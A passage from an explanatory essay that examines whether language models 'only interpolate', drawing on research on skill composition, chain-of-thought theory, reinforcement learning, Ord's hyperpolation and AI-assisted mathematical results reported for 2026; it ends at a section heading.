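Even with variety and incentive, accuracy falls as the nesting gets deeper. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, each extra function cut the score by about half or more, from 64% for two functions to around 6% for five and 2% for six. The shape of the combination also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller sums. Models trained by reinforcement learning produced tree shapes that were absent from their training, which is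 good evidence of recombination. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult even at the same depth. He and colleagues similarly found the largest failures on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. On these tasks, models trained on single steps did each step almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero.

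These experiments mostly require a network to handle the whole combination in one continuous piece of text. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, agree that language models are still unreliable at combining skills, even though they can now solve some superhuman tasks. They moved part of the combining out of the network and into a harness, the program that surrounds a model and decides what text it receives. In their preferred design, the model writes code that splits a task into small pieces and sends each piece to a fresh call of the same model. Each call gets a short, familiar kind of question even if the whole task is new.

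They trained a model with 30 billion parameters in this harness to find documents with similar writing styles, then tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. Without the harness, the same network improved about as much on the training task, but little of that improvement carried over to the mathematics problems. Much more carried over with the harness, and the system also handled tasks far longer than those in training. This suggests that a network's weakness at combining familiar parts within a single call need not limit the system built around it, as long as the task can be split into pieces the network handles well.

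## Many familiar steps in a row: reasoning, search and checking

A model that only interpolates at each step can still produce a result that is not interpolation. School addition is an example. A child who has memorised the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can add any two numbers. For 47 + 85, she adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13, so the answer is 132. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a training set of a hundred trillion sums would contain only about one in 10²⁶ of them. The child can add any of these pairs using steps she already knows.

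Repeating a familiar step doesn't always work this well. Suppose a model has learned to double numbers between 0 and 10, and has to double 3 several times. It gets 6, then 12, so the next number it has to double is outside its training range. Column addition avoids this because each step uses only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases however long the numbers are. So a limit on what a model can do in one step doesn't have to limit what it can do in many, as long as each step leads to another familiar one.

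But besides knowing the table of sums, the child has to move one column left each time, keep track of the carry and stop in the right place, even when the numbers are longer than any she has practised on. A sceptic can fairly ask whether trained models learn to do this.

### What written steps add in theory

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), which limits how many operations it can do one after another per token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially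 with the input's length.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a long list of instructions says how to rearrange them. Following the list is easy one instruction at a time. If the first instruction swaps the first and third cups, ABCDE becomes CBADE. But researchers widely believe that no TC⁰ circuit can give the final arrangement for lists of every length, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains. If they are right, any given transformer that has to answer at once will fail on long enough lists, whatever its training data. (Addition doesn't have this problem in theory, because a circuit of fixed depth can work out all the carries in parallel.)

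This is the kind of limit sceptics need, since it applies to a specific task and holds however the model is trained. But it comes from the fixed number of layers, not from where new inputs lie relative to the training data. It also disappears if the transformer can write down the arrangement after each instruction. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the text serves as memory and each pass has to do at most one rearrangement.

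How much the written steps help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do anything a finite-state machine can, which includes tracking the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as the square or the cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class computer scientists usually treat as efficiently solvable. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

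These theorems are about what a transformer can express, meaning that suitable parameters exist. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the operation that looks up earlier tokens) and a slightly modified normalisation step. They don't show that training will find the right parameters, and often it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues' models could clearly express the missing pair of letter operations, since they learned it from a few examples of it, but they didn't learn it from the other three pairs.

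### How errors build up and how checking helps

A common objection to long chains of steps is that errors build up. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps the figure is about 0.004%.

The same arithmetic applies to failures on long problems. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle with eight discs (255 moves) about 77% of the time, but with twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Because a small, constant error rate would produce such a steep fall, a breakdown on larger puzzles like the one Apple's researchers reported doesn't by itself show that the models had left their training distribution.

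Now suppose that a perfect checker tests each step and the model gets up to three independent tries at it. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, so all 100 steps succeed about 99.99% of the time. The whole task takes only about 101 tries on average. Even a checker that tests only the final answer helps a lot, because ten independent attempts at all 100 steps would include a correct one about 99% of the time.

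These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the model gets one step in a thousand wrong however often it tries, success over 100 steps drops to about 90%. If retrying fixes none of its errors, success is back at 37%. A checker that lets through a tenth of the wrong steps also brings success down to about 90%.

The biggest problem is that many tasks have no reliable checker. A short program can test whether a route through a maze is valid, but nobody has a program that can reliably tell whether a legal argument is sound or a business plan will work, and the people involved may not find out for years. A second model can review the first one's work, but it may well miss the same errors. Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given, which may not be the statement people meant to prove.

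### From short problems to long ones

Length generalisation is the ability to apply a learned procedure to inputs longer than those seen in training. Ordinary transformers are often bad at it, as Zhao and colleagues found with strings of three and five letters. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) got much further by relying on a model's frequent ability to handle problems slightly longer than those it trained on.

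Researchers trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. The digits were in reverse order, so that the model could start with the units, as people do on paper. The model then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, and the researchers trained it further on its own answers. They repeated this with one more digit each round. The model became almost perfect at adding numbers with up to 100 digits, although the researchers had only given it correct answers for numbers with up to 16.

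Sums in the usual digit order were harder. The model started from ten digits, and its performance collapsed after a few rounds because its mistakes became training data for the next round and caused more mistakes. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

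Multiplication needed a better filter. The models started with numbers of up to five digits and wrote out their working. Without a filter, a model got 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, this raised the accuracy of the new training answers from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters and a faster schedule, the models reached 100% accuracy on ten-digit multiplication after 19 rounds.

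Checking for agreement between models worked here because the models tended to make different mistakes, though agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. In a third task, finding the shortest path through a maze, models trained on paths of up to nine moves reached 30 moves by keeping only the answers that three models agreed on. Checking for agreement worked about as well as using a program to check whether each move was legal.

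These experiments are good evidence that the range of the original examples doesn't fix the range of problems a model can eventually solve. The model that added 100-digit numbers had trained on sums nearly that long, but it had produced the answers to those sums itself, so the training data can't set a fixed limit on what it can do.

The method has clear limits. Lee and colleagues supplied the problems and knew exactly how to make them slightly harder, which is difficult in areas such as historical research. The method also requires the model to solve some of the problems at the next level of difficulty. When the model had to multiply without writing out the steps, it didn't generalise far enough beyond its training for the process to start.

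### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers of large models usually use a checker instead of agreement, and reward the model for answers that pass. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

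Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model's chance of solving a problem on one try is p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A large k therefore gives credit for problems that the model can solve but rarely does. For example, a problem that it solves on 1% of tries has a 1% chance of counting as solved at k = 1 and about a 92% chance at k = 256.

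Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the original base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the score on one try from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score on 256 tries fell.

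Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more training or more interaction with an environment might change it.

Newer evidence supports them in part. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released versions on tasks that require using software tools over several turns. On a simulated online shop, the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B always completed rose from zero in the base version to 26% in the released version. But the share it completed at least once in 128 tries fell from over 85% to 56%. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so reinforcement learning may not be responsible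 for the whole drop.

A model can gain new abilities even as its average score falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model with 7 billion parameters had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers attribute this to training on problems the model could already solve some of the time. A problem it solves once in eight tries is almost certain to be solved at least once in 256, so more practice on it can hardly raise the score on 256 tries, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, the score on 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

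The difficulty of the practice problems matters too. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that size. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with up to 20 operations, by as much as 42%. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues mostly used school and competition mathematics problems, which appear often in base models' training data.

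In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues, models learned to combine familiar steps in new ways, which also counts against the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning were near zero early in training and grew as training continued.

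Sharpening can matter a lot even if it adds nothing new at any single step. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing 100 steps from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. A test of single steps would show this as sharpening, while a test that allowed 128 tries at the whole task would almost certainly show it as a new ability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of tries. Saying that the base model could already do a task therefore means little without a realistic number of tries and a way to recognise the correct one.

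The dispute also does little to support the argument that models are limited because they only interpolate. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base models could already solve the problems in question. That would show which stage of training produced the ability, but it wouldn't show that models lack it.

### Feedback as new information

Imitation gives a model only the information in its examples. Running a program, playing out a game or submitting a proof to a checker produces a result that may not be in any training text. The best-known case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which had no human games to interpolate between. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaZero dropped the imitation of human players that its predecessor AlphaGo had started from, and learned stronger play from games against itself.

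A model can use a checker to find consequences of the rules that neither its training data nor a quick look at the rules would reveal. In a strict logical sense, playing a game adds no information, because the rules already determine who wins from any position. But the winner still has to be worked out, just as someone who knows the rules of arithmetic still has to do the calculation to find the factors of a 300-digit number.

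A single pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average result carries about 0.08 bits, and if it always fails, the result carries none. This is why reinforcement learning often stalls on problems that a model never solves.

More detailed feedback can get learning started. *RL Grokking Recipe* used programming puzzles in a newly invented notation, and a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them, even with 128 tries. Rewarding it only for fully correct programs taught it nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which raised the rate of full successes slightly, though it was still below 1%. When they returned to rewarding only complete solutions, the rate stayed that low for about 450 training steps, then suddenly climbed,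 and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles. Because the notation was new, the model can't have found the solutions in its original training data.

Feedback can also help while a model is in use, with no change to its parameters. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. A system that doesn't know the director has to search for the name first, then use it in a second search. Repeating the first search a thousand times wouldn't answer the question. They also report that, out of 100 such questions, reinforcement learning let a model solve five that it couldn't solve before, but it could no longer solve one that it previously could. A difference this small could easily be chance.

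*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes this kind of system as a closed loop. Each call to the model still predicts the next token, but the surrounding program can carry out the output as an action and put the result into the next prompt. "Just next-token prediction" accurately describes a single call, but it leaves out the new information that comes from these results.

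Feedback doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right thing, even when the checker is exact. Shen and colleagues trained models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles whose best moves were known. On hard puzzles, the training led the models to play correct moves that they had almost never played before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training tasks and still switch to a brittle one on unfamiliar tasks. A checker can catch that failure only if someone can run it on the unfamiliar tasks.

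## Leaving the space of existing examples: hyperpolation and new discoveries

Some people accept that models can go well beyond their training examples but think that a real discovery has to leave the space in which all the examples lie. The philosopher Toby Ord defined this idea in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* and used it to explain why AI had made no discoveries by 2024.

### Predicting in a direction where the data don't vary

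The weights that define the convex hull can't be negative. If we allow negative weights but still require them to sum to one, we get the affine hull. For two points, the convex hull is the segment between them and the affine hull is the whole line through them. Ord classifies a prediction by where the new point lies:

- **Interpolation:** inside the convex hull.
- **Extrapolation:** outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull.
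- **Hyperpolation:** outside both.

Suppose we measure the height of a surface, but only at points where y = 1 and x is between −5 and 5. The heights follow the hyperbola √(x² + 1). Predicting the height at (2.5, 1) is interpolation if we haven't measured it, and predicting it at (10, 1) is extrapolation. Predicting it at (3, 4) is hyperpolation, because that point is outside the affine hull of the data, which is the line y = 1.

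Since y never changes in the data, the data don't show how it affects the height. Assuming that it has no effect gives a height of √(3² + 1), or about 3.2, at (3, 4). But Ord points out that the 1 in the formula could be y². The surface would then be √(x² + y²), a cone whose height at any point is that point's distance from the origin, and the prediction at (3, 4) would be 5. People make this kind of inference when they see a lamp throw a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge onto a wall, recognise the edge as a slice through a cone of light, and predict whether a hand held in mid-air will be lit.

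Infinitely many other surfaces fit the same data. For example, a cone centred on (0, 2) has the same slice at y = 1 but gives a height of about 3.6 at (3, 4). Ord prefers the cone centred on the origin because it is simpler than the slice, a hyperbola whose formula contains an arbitrary constant that the cone's formula lacks. Few formulas are that simple, so the data can single one out. If the whole surface were more complicated than the slice, too many surfaces of similar complexity would fit.

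It also helps that the data points, though they all share one value of y, lie in many directions from the origin and at every distance from 1 to about 5.1. The data can therefore support the guess that the cone's height depends only on distance from the origin. The point (3, 4) is at distance 5, so a model that used distance as its coordinate would be interpolating when it predicted the height there. Whether a prediction counts as hyperpolation thus depends on the coordinates, as it does for interpolation and extrapolation.

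A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* objected that Ord had shown hyperpolation working only when the examples are slices of a simpler whole, whereas interpolation works for any set of points. Ord acknowledges in the paper that such slices may be the only cases where there is a better answer than assuming the new direction makes no difference.

### When the data already fill the space

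Hyperpolation is often impossible in raw coordinates. In a space of d dimensions, the affine hull of d + 1 points is the whole space unless the points all lie in a smaller flat space. For small grey images with 784 pixels, 785 training images that meet this condition are enough to stop any new image from counting as hyperpolation, however strange it is. If one corner pixel is black in every training image, hyperpolation is possible but can be trivial, since an image with a grey speck in that corner would qualify.

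The definition does work well on Marcus's even and odd numbers. In binary, the even numbers all end in 0, so every point in their affine hull does too. If a network trains on every even number from 0 to 14 except 6, then 6 is extrapolation, because 0110 is 0010 plus 0100 minus 0000. But 7, or 0111, is hyperpolation because it ends in 1. The definition therefore separates the numbers his network could handle from those it couldn't, which the convex hull doesn't. His network's failure doesn't show that networks in general can't hyperpolate, since one that shared its connections across digits would copy the final 1 correctly.

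For richer data, Ord suggests replacing the flat affine hull with a curved manifold. For example, the positions of mobile phones lie close to the Earth's surface, so interpolation and extrapolation would follow the surface, and hyperpolation would move above or below it. Under this definition, the double exposure of a chair counts as hyperpolation, even though it is inside the convex hull of the real views.

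To apply hyperpolation to art and science, Ord needs a space of ideas. Nobody has coordinates for such a space, so experts have to judge whether a proof leaves the space of existing ideas, usually after the proof is known.

### Ord's explanation of the missing discoveries

Ord thinks weakness at hyperpolation is a big part of what limits the creativity of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. To make something good and new, a model needs some way to judge which new things are good. Judging this is much easier close to known examples than in a direction where there are none.

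He admits that creativity is hard to measure, but he calls it suggestive that no foundation model seemed to have discovered anything new in mathematics or science. *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, an essay that popularised his argument, puts the number of wholly AI-driven scientific discoveries at "precisely zero". This evidence no longer holds. The essay's complaint about bad jokes may still be fair, but the quality of jokes is harder to check than new theorems.

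Ord's own examples also suggest that the weakness may not be permanent. Some models turn a photograph into a short video, which is hyperpolation because a photograph contains only one moment in time. They do it well because each training example pairs a still image with what happened next. Ord presumes they learn this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating among those examples. A model can therefore learn to hyperpolate by interpolating, if its training data contain enough examples of hyperpolation. The mathematical literature may supply such examples, since it contains many cases of someone generalising a known result in a new direction.

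Ord also gives evolution as an example. Mutations change the letters of DNA, the environment tests the results, and over three billion years this produced eyes and wings where there had been only single cells. A fixed set of symbols did not confine evolution to existing kinds of organism. Ord similarly remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible. A language model also writes in a fixed set of symbols, and in mathematics a proof checker can test what it writes.

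### The results of 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a problem about distances between points that Paul Erdős had raised in 1946. A more famous result followed in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid, and includes a version written for the proof checker Lean. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026).

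Credit for this result is disputed. Tech Times UK reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of exploiting leaked details of their research. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related equations and released their own papers at about the same time.

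In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains the ideas behind Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. The strategy, which came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, builds a flow in stages, each time adding small, rapidly varying ripples to the existing motion. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the slower motion amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, just in time for the next stage. Earlier versions of the method needed an outside force that was not completely smooth. With heavy help from AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant with a smooth force that worked for several fluid equations and that Tao thought likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. If the accusation against OpenAI is right, its agents had a head start from other people's ideas. But those people were also relying heavily on AI, so the dispute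 is about who deserves credit and doesn't show that AI contributed little.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the flow can break down with no outside force, again using AI heavily. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the proof follows one of the expected routes. It computes an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution exists close to it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to assess because it exists only as an enormous Lean file. According to Tao, a very early analysis suggests that it uses the full power of two highly developed areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

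Between these results, on 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% of them solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was roughly 9%. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples.

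Only about a fifth of the October results were counterexamples. AI could have found those by trying odd cases until one disproved a conjecture, as people often suspect, but that method can't explain the rest.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the big news in mid-2025 was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A little over a year later, AI systems had solved dozens of open math problems within a few months, alone or by giving people heavy assistance.

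### What was new in the unit distance proof

The Erdős result is the easiest to examine for new ideas, because nine mathematicians simplified the proof and commented on it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) also traces which parts of the proof were already known.

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, a point far from the edges has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 5² also equals 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into 1. By choosing the distance well, Erdős got the number of pairs to grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that if we write the largest possible number of pairs as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The model found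 arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In one simplified version that amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount above zero disproves the conjecture.

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to a number field of degree 2, one of infinitely many number fields. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose another number field and take larger and larger pieces of it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives Erdős's result again whichever field one chooses, so it gives no encouragement to continue. The model instead kept the size limit on the pieces fixed and let the degree of the field grow without limit.

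Most of the parts were already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number fields with the right properties. Other researchers had used such towers in coding theory and in sphere packing in many dimensions. One counting step resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient.

This step resembles Ord's method for finding the cone. He replaced the constant 1 with the variable y², and his paper lists replacing constants with variables as one way to hyperpolate. The model likewise turned the degree, a constant in Erdős's construction, into a variable. The comparison is loose, because nobody has coordinates for a space of proofs. But it would be hard to define hyperpolation in mathematics so that it includes Ord's step and clearly excludes the model's.

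The nine mathematicians differ on how impressive the idea is. Arul Shankar concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked with similar effort, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic". He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

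*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that found the same central construction in 15 rounds of exploration. This suggests that the OpenAI model's result was not just luck, and that the idea could be reached from the existing literature.

### Do these discoveries count?

Even severe critics of the AI companies accept that the results are real. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories say that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is only a means to understanding and that mass-producing answers could harm mathematics. Other critics argue that the discoveries are less than they seem.

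The astrophysicist Adam Frank argues in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that people chose the problems and supplied the history of earlier work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams similarly says that mathematicians first have to work out what the good conjectures are. This account of who did what is accurate, but Ord's 2024 test asked only for new results. Most human research would also fail a test that required researchers to come up with their own problems. Andrew Wiles became famous for proving a theorem that Fermat had stated more than 350 years earlier, and doctoral students often work on problems suggested by their supervisors.

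AI may still turn out to be bad at choosing problems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want for their subject instead of waiting to see what happens. That is good advice whether or not AI learns to ask good questions. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine commentators on the Erdős result, guesses that AI will soon learn to do this.

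Frank also argues that mathematics was always going to suit machines because, like chess, it follows formal rules, but he wrote this after the results. Formal rules make a proof easy to check but not easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has stayed open for more than 160 years. His point about experiments is stronger. He says AI can help to design an experiment but can't anticipate what a clever new one will find. That limits human theorists just as much, and Frank says that Einstein depended on years of other people's experiments.

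A more serious argument is that AI only reuses known methods. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) said in August that AI results were generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. It deserves credit for predicting this before the autumn's results. Counterexamples were a small share of the October results, but expert accounts so far mostly fit the second category. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that he had recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart".

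Sauer also called those solutions "deeply creative", and repeated the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. By that standard, much admired human work is recombination too. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, compares the Erdős result to Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known cases in which a person settled an open problem with a short, clever argument. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he writes of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". A proof can therefore reuse known methods and still contain new ideas.

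Gowers suggests measuring how far a proof is from what experts know by the length of the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert with no hints could try every possible string, so if the string has k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. He thinks the Erdős result needs only a short string, starting with "look for a counterexample". He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer one, because it used several surprising ideas.

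Sheer numbers achieve little by this measure. If 10,000 agents each try a different string, they make up for only about 13 bits of hints, since 2¹³ is 8,192. A proof that needed 40 bits would take about a trillion tries. If AI systems regularly find proofs that need long hints, they must be choosing promising ideas rather than just trying many. In May, Gowers was relieved that the Erdős result was a counterexample, but he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The autumn proofs seem to support him, although their hint lengths still have to be worked out.

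The autumn proofs also challenge Ord's explanation of AI's limits. If they involved hyperpolation, models are better at it than he thought. If they didn't, a system can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics without hyperpolation, and being bad at it limits models much less than he suggested.

The remaining argument is that AI has produced no new theory on the scale of relativity. Nothing in the 2026 record clearly refutes this, though almost no human scientist has produced one either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, objects to the "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each AI achievement by naming another that would really impress them. That criticism is unfair to Ord, who had already given quantum mechanics, Mendelian inheritance and non-Euclidean geometry in 2024 as examples of ideas that opened new directions. But he also included a much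 lower bar, any new result at all, which AI has now passed.

It is also too early to expect a clear answer. Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored it until 1900. Most mathematicians also took decades to accept non-Euclidean geometry. Mathematicians could sooner apply Litt's distinction between problems that a clever argument can solve and problems that need new theory. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because many mathematicians expected it to need new theory, and they still have to work out whether Alpöge's Lean file contains any.

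## Whether the label helps or misleads capability forecasts

In 2024, Ord argued that a weakness in how models work explained why they had discovered nothing, but the discoveries of 2026 made that argument out of date. Many AI forecasts rest on a similar but much shorter argument, in which someone calls a model "just interpolation" or "fancy autocomplete" and concludes that it won't do some task for a long time, if ever. Such phrases are deflationary labels, used to suggest that a system can do less than it seems to. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) uses such a label more carefully. It grants that LLMs can infer the structure of a task, but insists that at their core they are "autoregressive statistical models", which predict each word from the ones before it.

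To get from "it interpolates" to "it won't do X by year Y", a forecaster must also assume that nothing that interpolates in this sense can do X, and that the systems of year Y will still interpolate in the same sense. People often leave the second assumption unstated, but it matters a lot because developers keep changing their systems.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of each claim and treats the two as independent. There is then a 64% chance that both are true, in which case X won't happen. The argument doesn't apply in the other 36%, where at least one claim is false, so the forecaster needs other evidence to estimate how likely X is in that case. A label can justify leaning against X, but it can justify a forecast of 1% or 2% only if both claims are nearly certain.

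### When a low-level description sets a limit

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the "redescription fallacy" of arguing that a system can't model a mental capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing. Both descriptions are true, but what a piano or a brain can do depends on how its parts are organised.

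Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that we can infer little about how a model meets its training objective from knowing the objective. One of their examples is "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right, typically while becoming simpler inside. "Curve fitting" describes the network equally well before and after this change, so a forecaster can't use the label to predict it.

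Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that a model has the ability in question. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that an LLM is a "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a huge table, and then checking whether the evidence refutes it. This seems the right way to use a deflationary description, because it leads to the clear prediction that the model will fail on questions that aren't in the table.

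They also say the inference is valid only with evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the task. The best such evidence is a proof, and a famous one concerns the perceptron, an early network with one layer of trained connections. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It can't learn to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output has to be 0, so the threshold can't be negative. For the output to be 1 when either input alone is 1, each weight has to be above the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights is above it too, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, whatever data it was trained on.

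Here the low-level description does imply a limit, because the proof starts from weights and a threshold and identifies a task the network cannot do. That limit was still a poor basis for forecasts about neural networks in general, since a second layer of connections removes it. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021), a sceptical paper, reports that researchers devised more sophisticated models to overcome the limits of early networks, and that the "previously devastating criticisms vanished".

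A more recent proof, in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), applies to any model that has access to a set of records only through a description in words. Suppose a report says that a shop "did well in March", and eight sales figures are equally consistent with that. Nobody can pick the right one more than one time in eight. The general proof uses information theory to derive a minimum error rate that depends on the question and the description but not on the model, so more training won't remove this limit. But the limit also applies to a person reading the same report, and it disappears if someone gives the model the shop's accounts.

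### LeCun's table

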